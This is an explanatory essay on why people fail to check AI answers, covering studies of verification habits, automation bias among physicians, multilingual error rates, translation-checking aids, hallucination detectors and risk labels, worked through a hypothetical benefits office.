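Even these trained searchers sometimes failed to find evidence. One asked a chatbot for sources three times and got invented references and the same two links, which were only partly relevant. Another searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, because the phrase in the paper was just "mind perception".

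Once they had a source, the academics could judge it quickly. They threw out blogs, recognised minor journals and looked up authors' publication records. A claimant comparing a forum post, a charity's leaflet and last year's policy manual may not know which to believe. Even the academics made mistakes. One discarded a paper because a search tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

Checking an AI's answer can do more harm than good when people judge sources badly, because the web often repeats the AI's mistake. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked people which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Their chatbot answered Venezuela, but the correct answer is Colombia, according to recent statistics. Wikipedia's list of the most biodiverse countries also put Venezuela ahead of Colombia, so anyone who checked there would have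 become more confident in the error.

They asked 199 people six such questions. Each person saw three right and three wrong chatbot answers, randomly arranged, with a web search button on the same page. A browser extension recorded which sites participants opened. Half of the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the other half had a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!"

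82 people opened a source other than an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 never did. Only 54 did so for some questions and not others, although 115 said afterwards that they checked under certain conditions. The chatbot's accuracy had no measurable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. People looked elsewhere less if they generally trusted chatbots, and more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot.

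Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking is mainly a matter of personal habit. Their design makes habit look especially strong, though, because every correct answer earned the same £0.10, about 29 seconds' pay at the study's hourly rate. Participants never had to weigh a trivial error against a serious one. People at a benefits office face both kinds of error, so their checking may vary more from one answer to the next.

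Opening more ordinary websites was not associated with better answers, partly because the researchers tested hard cases by choosing wrong answers that were common in search results. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but a given person did no better on the questions where they consulted more of them. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of person who consults other AI tools rather than from using the tools.

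People were more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers when it was warm. The estimated effect was nearly as large for correct answers but narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth probably makes people more likely to agree whether or not the chatbot is right. People who felt familiar with a topic were also more likely to accept wrong answers about it, so that feeling was evidently a poor guide to what they knew.

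The sample leaves out many ordinary users, because most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient, in which case the true share of people who never check would be higher than in the sample.

Beginners who can't judge an answer may still do well to follow it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell harmless moles from skin cancer in photographs, with help from an AI that classified 10 of 12 images correctly. The AI raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Without any explanation, correct advice raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.6. With an explanation written by a language model, those effects grew to 13.4 and 21.1 points.

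At those rates, explained advice helps on average as long as the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. Deferring to the AI was sensible for people who knew nothing about moles, but the explanations didn't enable them to check its answers, so they couldn't catch its errors in the two cases out of 12 where it was wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found something similar for tutoring decisions, where written reasoning increased overreliance while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect.

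### Where an expert's check fails

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who improved with the AI's help even when it was wrong. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and compare the AI's answer with it, whereas lay people use the answer to form an opinion.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy much further. Xu says in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first.

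Wrong advice does a lot of harm to experts who start from a high level of accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced to rate the mammogram correctly, but over half of their ratings were still wrong.

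Language models have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual sources. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

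Physicians whose AI recommendations were error-free scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That gap is averaged over six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they occurred. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants chose to use it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

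Experts sometimes fail because checking has become routine. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed one academic who suspected that a quotation was invented, found it in the paper, and left the next two unchecked. Others put off checking until they needed the material for a paper or thesis. Waiting saves time on material they never use, but by the time they check, they may have forgotten which statements came from the chatbot.

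*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathology with 28 participants, found that people who were more confident in their own unaided judgement relied less on AI advice, as did those with more clinical experience. But people who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A caseworker's confidence in an answer may therefore come from her own knowledge, or just from having read something that sounds right.

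Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that experts often don't realise an AI is wrong even when the results show it. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. In fact, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each result immediately but generally kept trusting the labels. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise it.

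Part of the reason is that the physicians gave the drug less often to patients with the low label, and so saw fewer of them recover. Similarly, if the assistant at the benefits office wrongly suggests that students rarely qualify, a caseworker could submit few applications from students and so see few approved. The physicians couldn't use their medical knowledge because the disease and the drug were invented. A caseworker could read the rule, but the results she sees would give her no reason to.

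Experts do catch many errors when they have something to compare the answer with. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical model. Cardiologists overseeing the model mostly identified such content, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. In one case, the model attributed a heart abnormality to a scan whose report didn't mention it. A doctor can find such an error by reading the report, but can only correct a wrong mammogram rating by judging the image again. This may explain much of the difference between the cardiologists and the radiologists. It also fits the finding, cited in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

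### Too little time or too little reason

*Stuck on Suggestions* also varied time pressure. Under time pressure, people moved further from their own judgement towards the AI's, and the average weight they gave its advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The increase was statistically significant but modest, and the measure covers good advice as well as bad.

Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, describes one in which people short of time were less likely to depart from a recommendation they had seen at the start. In another, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to switch to it. Both results make sense if hurried people stick with whatever came first. A chatbot's user normally reads the AI's answer before forming her own, so hurry should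 make her more likely to accept it, even when it is wrong.

A heavy workload can make even a short check too expensive. Suppose the caseworker's two-minute check also delays everyone waiting to see her, and their time, like hers, is worth €0.25 a minute. With eight people in the queue, the check costs €4.50 in total, exactly what it is worth. With nine, it costs more than it saves. The caseworker is as skilled as before and cares as much, but each minute she spends checking costs more because more people are waiting.

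More time doesn't help someone who has no reason to check, and researchers usually test for this by paying people to be right. Higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, where people could easily check an answer by following the path through the maze. Results are less encouraging when checking is difficult.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people given AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong. Financial incentives made people more willing to admit it, with or without advice, but the advice still reduced their willingness by about as much as before. The incentives also increased the number of correct answers, but only when people had AI advice. Incentives therefore made people somewhat more careful with AI advice, but still less careful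 than people who had no advice.

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more to lose took longer to decide but tended to defer to wrong advice more often, though the evidence for this tendency was not conclusive. If the tendency is real, people who can't tell whether advice is good may rely on it more when the stakes are higher.

An office can investigate why its caseworkers don't check answers by reducing the workload of some of them and seeing whether they check more. If they don't, it can try telling them what happened to the clients they advised. More time or motivation would do little to help a first-time claimant. She already has good reason to get the answer right and may have a free afternoon, but in 20 minutes of checking she catches only three errors in ten.

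### Whether relying on AI makes later checks harder

People learn to spot errors partly by practising, so an AI that does the work for them could make their later checks slower or less accurate. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab tested this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, using news items that each paired a headline with a picture. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether items were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

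Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But when people judged new items without it right afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than at the start. Almost all of the decline was in recognising fakes, while people recognised real news as well as before.

The result is weaker evidence of lost skill than it first appears. At the beginning of the week-four session, before anyone had used the chatbot again, accuracy was only 6.8 points below its starting level, a difference that could be chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains at least part of the larger drop. They had no comparison group doing the task without AI, so they can't rule out that people got bored with judging headlines.

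The sample was also small. The researchers recruited 105 people in the United States and Britain, of whom 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. Each score rests on about four new items per person. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong, so participants could not discover that it could be mistaken.

Even a temporary drop would matter at the benefits office, because a caseworker who uses the assistant all day always judges answers shortly after using AI. If her detection rate fell from 90% to 75%, a check would still be worth much more (€3.75) than the time it takes her (€0.50). But she would miss 25 of every 100 errors she checked instead of 10.

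A user might not notice that she is getting worse at detection. In *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Conner-Simons writes that roughly a quarter of the participants felt they were getting better at detection while performance declined. Someone who overestimates her detection rate will overvalue her checks and be too sure of the answers that pass.

Evidence from practising doctors suggests that using AI may erode skill, but there are other possible explanations. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without AI and 25.3% of those done with it. Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain why the rate with AI was also lower than before, but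 a change in the patients or the workload might.

### Training users

Training could make people better at checking by giving them a more realistic idea of how often the AI is wrong, showing them where to look, or teaching them to read a source critically. It would also help them with the general-purpose chatbots they use at home, where no benefits office is responsible for the answer. Several researchers who study overreliance, including the MIT group, recommend training.

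The evidence that training users works is weak. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who rated their knowledge of AI and chatbots more highly did better when the chatbot was wrong. They did not check more often, so their knowledge may have helped them judge what they found. But the researchers trained nobody, and people who know about chatbots differ from others in many ways.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that AI-literacy training increases the benefit doctors get from a language model. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of such training, but planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points, so the training did not fully protect them. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial didn't include any.

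Teaching people only to be suspicious can also lead them to reject right answers. In Yazan and colleagues' data, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones. They were slightly less accurate overall, even though half of the answers were wrong. General suspicion would do more damage with an assistant that is right 95% of the time. Useful training therefore has to be specific, for example by teaching caseworkers that the assistant tends to leave out conditions on age and disability.

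A chatbot could do some of the teaching itself. In the MIT study, people detected more fakes on their own after the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, although they were less accurate during those conversations. The link was weak, and the researchers looked at 21 conversational strategies, so it could easily be a coincidence.

Suppose an hour's training halves the claimant's checking time to 10 minutes and doubles her detection rate to 60%. Each check is now worth €3 and costs €2.50, so she gains €0.50 per check. The training costs her €15, which she recovers after 30 checks, but few claimants will ever ask that many questions. An hour's training that raises a caseworker's detection rate from 90% to 95% adds only €0.25 to the value of each check, but at 20 checks a day she recovers the cost in three days. Training therefore pays best for frequent users, who tend to be better at checking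 already.

Training also does little to lighten the claimant's burden. Without training, she doesn't check, and undetected errors cost her an average of €5 per answer. With training, she spends €2.50 worth of time checking each answer and still loses an average of €2 to errors she misses, for a total of €4.50. If the office's caseworker checked the same answer, it would take €0.50 worth of paid time and leave the claimant with an average loss of €0.50.

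## Checking answers across languages

The first-time claimant's 20-minute check depends on her reading the manual's language easily. Someone who doesn't can face three more burdens at once. The assistant may give more wrong answers in her language, she may find fewer sources in it to check them against, and the sources and warnings that do exist may be in a language she reads poorly.

Suppose one claimant reads Amharic, an Ethiopian language, and only a little English, the language of the office's manual. Suppose 500 of the assistant's 10,000 monthly answers go to people like her. If 5% of those answers were wrong, and these readers checked 30% of their answers and caught 70% of the errors in the ones they checked, as other users do, about 20 of the 25 wrong answers would get through. If 10% were wrong, and they checked 10% of their answers and caught 30% of the errors in those, 48 or 49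 of the 50 wrong answers would get through.

Most of that increase comes from the higher error rate. Doubling that rate by itself raises uncaught errors from 20 to about 40, while weaker checking by itself raises them only to 24, because users catch few errors to begin with. These figures are invented, and real error rates by language depend heavily on the model.

### Error rates by language

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, gave five models Wikipedia articles in English, German, Danish and Icelandic, with 1,000 questions per language. The correct answer to each question appeared word for word in the article. The researchers trained a separate program on planted errors, then used it to mark anything in a model's answer that the article didn't support. The table gives the share of answers in which the program marked at least one error. Parameters are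 the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

| Parameters | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| 12–14 billion | 2–3% | 4–6% | 12–13% | 26–27% |
| 32–70 billion | 1–3% | 6% | 8–9% | 18–19% |

The smallest model made the most errors in every language. Models with 32–70 billion parameters made fewer errors than those with 12–14 billion in Danish and Icelandic, but not in German. Even the two largest models made at least six times as many errors in Icelandic as in English. The true gap may be smaller, because the program probably raises more false alarms in languages where it had poorer training material. The test also measures only whether an answer sticks to a text the model is given, so the results apply to an assistant answering from a manual but not to one answering from memory.

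All five models date from 2025 and are far weaker than the best current assistants, so an office using one of those assistants should not rely on these rates. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results for its current models on a multiple-choice exam in general knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable, scores 98.5% as high in Yoruba as in English, and 99.2% as high in Swahili. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, the figures are 87.0% and 94.0%. An earlier version of the page listed no Yoruba score above 80.3%. That version used a different translation of the exam, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but such figures go out of date quickly.

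Reporting a model's score in another language as a percentage of its English score can make the difference in errors look small. If an assistant is right 95% of the time in English, its error rate is 5%. In a language where it scores 98.5% of its English result, the error rate rises to 6.4%, and at 87% it rises to over 17%. An office that picks a small model to save money and tests it only in English would miss this increase in errors.

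Picking one of four options is also easier than most of what claimants want from an assistant. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asia, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 on mathematics in English and 96.4 in the region's less-resourced languages (those with little digital text for training). On a question-answering test, its score fell from 87.9 to 81.7. Open-weight models' scores fell much further. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools, seem to lose more outside English. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on a single try was 14 points lower in ten other languages than in English, and 17.5 points lower when it had to succeed on all three tries. Faulty translation of the tasks may explain part of that gap.

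The gap between English and other languages is sometimes small. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four leading models of 2025 on 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English. The largest gap in favour of English was 2.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher in Persian.

*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) tested models by changing only the language of the passage they read. Five models from different laboratories read professionally translated articles and answered the same questions, always in English. Their scores, which measure word overlap with a reference answer, were about 17% lower for passages in 16 other languages than for English ones. Scores were 13% lower even for Portuguese, which has plenty of digital text, so most of the loss came from the passage not being in English.

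Some of it may be wording, since a model that has read the English passage can repeat its exact words. But human judges also preferred the answers based on better-resourced languages in 61.6% of the comparisons where they had a preference, so wording probably isn't the whole explanation. If the benefits office has its manual in several languages, the assistant may do better reading the English version, even when it replies in Amharic.

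Leading models also differ a lot. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate texts through several languages and back. The top models all did well on major languages, but on African and South American languages with little digital text, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 for quality and the next best model scored 43.7. Asking a model which languages it supports doesn't help much. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found that small changes in the question altered models' answers, and that models often failed to reply in the requested language when it was a less-resourced one.

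Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that quality varies by language, and the company advises its customers to test the languages they need. The office therefore needs a separate sample of marked answers for each language. If a language brings in only 40 questions a month, collecting 150 real answers takes nearly four months, so staff may have to write test questions.

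### Finding a source and paying for the connection

A claimant who doubts an answer needs a source to check it against. *Alignment Debt* cites studies that mapped Wikipedia's articles by the places they are about. A large share are about North America and Western Europe, while much of Africa has little coverage. Local reference works can also be scarce, and academic databases often charge for access.

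*Alignment Debt* is a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work they do because AI tools fit their circumstances badly. The researchers sorted the reported problems into four types, and one person could have several types. They were able to score 385 of the respondents.

| Type of burden | Typical complaints | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | misunderstands my accent or language, lacks cultural awareness | 51.9% |
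| Infrastructural | needs a stronger signal, loads slowly | 43.1% |
| Epistemic (reliability) | gives wrong answers, doesn't list its sources | 33.8% |
| Interaction | hard to write prompts or be understood | 14.0% |

Of the people who reported reliability problems, 91.5% said they checked answers against an outside source, compared with 80.8% of the others. Unreliable answers may have made them more careful. But people who check more also find more problems, as with the Indian law students who had come across invented citations. The most common reliability complaint was missing sources, which 19.0% of users mentioned, about twice as many as mentioned wrong answers. People who made this complaint were probably already in the habit of looking at sources.

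People who had language problems with the tools were not clearly more likely to check the answers (86.0% did, compared with 82.7% of those who had no such problems).

The researchers also found a correlation of only 0.147 between the number of burdens a person had and the number of different sources they used for checking, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People with one type of burden used 1.48 sources on average and people with all four used 3.50, but only six people had all four. The typical person with one, two or three types used a single source. Total burden is therefore a poor predictor of how thoroughly somebody checks.

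These findings are self-reported, and anyone who named an outside source counted as a checker, however rarely they used it. The sample was also unusually well placed to use AI. The researchers recruited through social media and professional networks, 95% of respondents were under 35, and 85% had been to college or university. The questionnaire was available in English and French. The researchers expect the burdens to be heavier in the wider population, which seems likely.

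People with connection problems were slightly less likely to check answers than others (80.7% vs. 87.2%). The difference could be chance, but an obvious explanation is that looking something up requires the same connection that was causing trouble. Some respondents said they gave up on AI tools when the data cost more than the answer was worth.

The cost of a check should include data charges and the delay from a slow connection, as well as the time the user would otherwise spend. Suppose a user values her time at €1.50 an hour, so a four-minute check costs her €0.10. If the search and a scanned policy document use 20 megabytes at €2.50 a gigabyte, the data add €0.05. If a weak signal also doubles the time, the total rises to €0.25. She would then need to think an error two and a half times as likely before checking was worth it.

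Asking the assistant "Are you sure?" is the weakest kind of check, but it uses almost no data, while stronger checks use more. An office can narrow that difference by showing the relevant paragraph of the manual as plain text under each answer, so the user doesn't need a second download.

### Reading a source through machine translation

The paragraph from the manual would still be in English. The claimant could put it through a translation app, but how well that works depends on the direction of translation. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on sentences about COVID-19 in 36 languages. Many of the languages were chosen because aid organisations had needed them during the pandemic. The researchers scored each translation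 by its overlap with a human one and set minimum scores for calling it usable.

Among the priority languages, only Khmer and Lingala had a system that met both minimums for translation from English. Translation into English was much better. On the scale with a required minimum of 45, the best system scored 61 from Amharic into English and 36 from English into Amharic. Staff could probably make sense of a machine translation of the claimant's letter, but she couldn't rely on a machine translation of their reply.

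The minimums are rough. Overlap scores can penalise a good translation that uses different words, and the researchers compared their thresholds with human judgements only for translations from a few languages into English. Several of the language models they tested were small. Quality can also get worse over time. Google's score for Somali into English fell from 58 in 2023 to 37 in 2025, then rose to 59 in 2026, so an office that relies on a translation service has to keep testing it.

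Warnings are easier to translate than answers because their wording stays the same. The office can pay a translator once to write "This rule depends on your age" in good Amharic, then use the sentence thousands of times. It can do the same for the parts of the manual that people ask about most.

Readers are bad at noticing errors in machine translations. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. They saw four short messages in Spanish with English translations and chose which of two pictures matched each message; two of the translations were faulty. In one message, she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation began "Write letters and signs", which matched the picture of a wall of handwritten notes instead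 of the correct one of a decorated floor.

Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings. Those with none didn't rate the faulty translations as noticeably worse, even when the English was visibly odd. When the mistranslation pointed to the wrong picture, visitors with little or no Spanish tended to choose that picture.

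Xiao and colleagues found that people who did not know Spanish often relied on a translation because they could not judge it, rather than because they believed it was right. Telling such people to be careful is unlikely to help. Seeing the consequences of an error did make visitors reconsider using the tool, but in the experiment they learned after each choice whether they had been right, and a claimant rarely finds out so quickly.

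### Aids for judging a translation

People can judge a translation better with the right help. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish and asked them to imagine sending official COVID-19 advice to a Spanish-speaking neighbour.

Each participant saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations. Bilingual annotators had judged half of the translations safe to share and half in need of review. The participant first decided unaided whether each one was safe to share, and said how confident they were. They then saw the same sentence again with one of four aids and could change their mind. Each person had the same kind of aid throughout:

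- coloured highlights on parts of the Spanish that a program thought were wrong;
- a short explanation, written by a language model, of how good the translation was;
- a back-translation, which is the Spanish put back into English by machine;
- a table of questions about the text, with one column of answers from the original English and another from the back-translation.

In the table, a question about how long to isolate might have "14 days" in one column and "4 days" in the other.

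| Aid | Gain in accuracy | Final accuracy | Changed a right decision to a wrong one | Kept a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | not significant | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written explanation | 9.3% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 18.7% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question table | 16.1% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

The gains appear to be relative to each group's unaided accuracy rather than in percentage points. If so, the people with the question table had the highest final accuracy without gaining the most because they started from a higher level. Final accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the table and the back-translation.

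Highlights and explanations give users a judgment about possible errors. An English speaker who sees a highlighted Spanish word knows that something may be wrong there, but not what, and she can't read the word to find out. An explanation describes the problem, but she still has to trust that the model is right. People who got explanations were the most likely to abandon a correct decision, yet they rated explanations as helpful as others rated back-translations.

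The other two aids change the task to one the participant can do. She compares two pieces of English and decides whether any difference matters to the neighbour. As in the maze experiments, an aid helps when it makes checking much easier. The table's advantage over the explanation is also hard to attribute to a better model, because the same model generated both.

A back-translation can still mislead. The system may make a new mistake when translating back into English, or hide an error by turning a garbled Spanish sentence into sensible English. People in three of the four groups were also better at recognising good translations than bad ones. Each group had only about 18 people. A benefits office would hope that far fewer than half of its translations are bad, and people could be less alert to bad translations when they are rarer.

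The aids helped the sender, who could read the original. A caseworker who writes in English could use a question table to check the Amharic version before sending it. The claimant who receives it can read the Amharic but not the English, so an English back-translation doesn't help her. Ki and colleagues suggest building the questions differently for readers in her position, but they haven't tested this.

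### Automatic error detectors

If the claimant can't judge an answer herself, software could mark the doubtful ones for her. An error detector scores how likely each answer is to be wrong, for example by examining the model's internal activity as it starts to answer. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, EACL 2026) found that in languages the models handle poorly, the detectors' performance usually drops less than the models' does.

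The researchers asked four open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about the capitals of places, the models got 77% right on average in English and only about 28% in Bengali. Their best type of detector's score fell much less, from 79 to about 74. This score is the percentage chance that the detector rates a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

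The advantage was smaller on humanities exam questions. There the models' accuracy in Bengali fell from 66% to about 42%, and the detector's score fell from 79 to about 62, more than halfway to the score for guessing. Datta and colleagues think detectors' performance drops less than models' because classifying an answer as right or wrong is easier than choosing each word from a huge vocabulary.

These detectors had been trained on marked answers in the language of the test, and they needed that training. When the researchers trained one type of detector on English alone, its Urdu score on the capitals questions fell by about a third, to little better than guessing. Training it on all five languages brought the Urdu score back to 67, close to the 70 it reached when trained on Urdu alone. Detectors that compare several answers to the same question don't need this training, but they were less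 accurate in every language.

Answers may be harder to check in Amharic than in Bengali or Urdu, which have far more digital text than many languages. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) tested its detector on two older models. The detector did nearly as well in French as in English but worst in Amharic, where the models had learned few of the facts to begin with.

Programs that compare a claim with evidence can also fail across languages. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model given the correct evidence judged 80% of claims correctly in English, 71% in German, 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian. Nearly all of the claims were false, so in Romanian the model failed to reject most of them. The model is small and old, but cheap checking tools often use small models.

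The benefits office therefore can't buy a detector that works in English and switch it on for Amharic. Datta and colleagues trained their detector on about 2,000 marked answers per language for each set of questions. At two minutes an answer, marking that many would take about 67 hours from someone who knows both Amharic and the benefits rules, and an office may have only one such person.

Even a detector that works equally well in both languages misses more errors in the language where the assistant makes more. If it flags 70% of wrong answers, 500 answers with a 5% error rate contain seven or eight unflagged errors, and 500 with a 10% error rate contain 15. Claimants who read Amharic are also the least able to catch the unflagged errors themselves. Until the office has tested the detector in Amharic, it would do better to show no risk score on Amharic answers and have its Amharic speaker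 read the ones about who qualifies.

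## Labelling answers by their risk of error

A risk label reduces uncaught errors only if it leads people to check wrong answers that they would otherwise have accepted. Suppose the benefits office wants to put one on the answer telling the first-time claimant that her bus fares are deductible. It has four main options:

- a standing disclaimer under every answer, such as "This assistant can make mistakes";
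- a score for the whole answer, such as "85% confident" or "low confidence";
- marks on single claims or words, such as a red background behind "deductible";
- hedged wording in the answer itself, such as "I'm not sure, but travel may be deductible".

A disclaimer is the easiest label to add, because it needs no estimate of risk and is the same on every answer. That sameness means it can't help the claimant decide which answers to check. Scores, marks and hedges can help with this if the warnings are mostly on wrong answers.

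### How software estimates the risk

The cheapest estimate comes from word probabilities, which are a by-product of writing the answer. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that could come next. If "deductible" had a probability of 0.9, its uncertainty is 1 − 0.9, or 10%. Another measure, entropy, takes in all the candidate words:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

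Here *p* is the probability of each candidate. Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Two candidates at 97% and 3% give an entropy of 0.13, while two at 50% each give 0.69. Both measures mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording. For example, "Keep your receipts" and "save your receipts" may split the probability between them, although the advice is the same.

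Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Models tend to overstate their confidence, but an office can correct for that using answers its staff have marked right or wrong. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 80% of the time, the label should read 80%. The correction makes the label more accurate, but it doesn't help anyone find more errors, because the answers stay in the same order of risk.

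A method that takes more computing is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning. The model that gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would have failed this test. Generating five answers takes about five times as much computing as generating one.

None of the three methods detects a confident error. Suppose most of the web pages in the model's training text describe medical travel as deductible and omit the condition about age. The wrong answer then has high word probabilities and high stated confidence, and the model repeats it every time. Models in *Humanity's First Exam* got some questions wrong on every try, and where a model repeated the same mistake, comparing its answers would not have revealed it. Catching such an error requires a source outside the model, such as the office's manual.

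*When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the entropy of a model's word probabilities predicts its errors on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 ranks every wrong answer as riskier than every right one, entropy scored between 0.52 and 0.77 across four open-weight models. For the best of them, it scored 0.83 on biology but 0.69 on law. When entropy was low, all four models were wrong more often than it implied. A larger model's ratings of each question's difficulty predicted errors no better than chance (0.49). The models tested are much weaker than current ones, whose word probabilities may be more or less informative.

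### How good a label has to be

If 50 of 1,000 of the office's answers are wrong, a label that flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones will flag 35 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so 27% of the 130 flagged answers are wrong. Users who check only the flagged answers and detect 70% of the errors in them miss about 25 of the 50 errors. Without a label, users who check 300 answers at random and detect errors at the same rate miss about 40.

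| Label | Checks | Wrong answers checked | Errors caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 300 random checks | 300 | 15 | 10.5 | 39.5 |
| Flags 70% of wrong and 10% of right answers | 130 | 35 | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| Flags 30% of wrong and 10% of right answers | 110 | 15 | 10.5 | 39.5 |
| Flags 20% of wrong and 10% of right answers | 105 | 10 | 7 | 43 |

A label that flags 30% of wrong answers leaves 40 errors, the same number as random checking, but saves users 190 checks, or nearly 13 hours at four minutes each. If the label flags only 20%, more errors get through than with no label.

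If users check every flagged answer and no others, a label reduces uncaught errors only when it flags a larger share of wrong answers than users would have checked anyway. For claimants who would otherwise check 5% of answers, even the weakest label in the table helps, cutting uncaught errors from about 48 to 43. For caseworkers who would otherwise check half of all answers, the same label raises uncaught errors from 32 or 33 to 43.

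Few users will follow a label so strictly. More generally,

checking rate on wrong answers = flag rate × share of flagged answers checked + (1 − flag rate) × share of unflagged answers checked

where the flag rate is the share of wrong answers that the label flags. If users check half of the flagged answers and none of the others, even the best label in the table gets only 35% of wrong answers checked, barely more than the 30% without a label.

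That label also needs a better score than Sychev and colleagues found. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the label would need a result of about 0.90 on their measure to flag 70% of wrong answers and only 10% of right ones. With a result of 0.77, it would flag 41% of wrong answers for the same 10% of right ones. The best result on law questions, which are probably the closest to benefits rules, was 0.69. At that level the label would flag 28% of wrong answers, just short of the 30% it needs.

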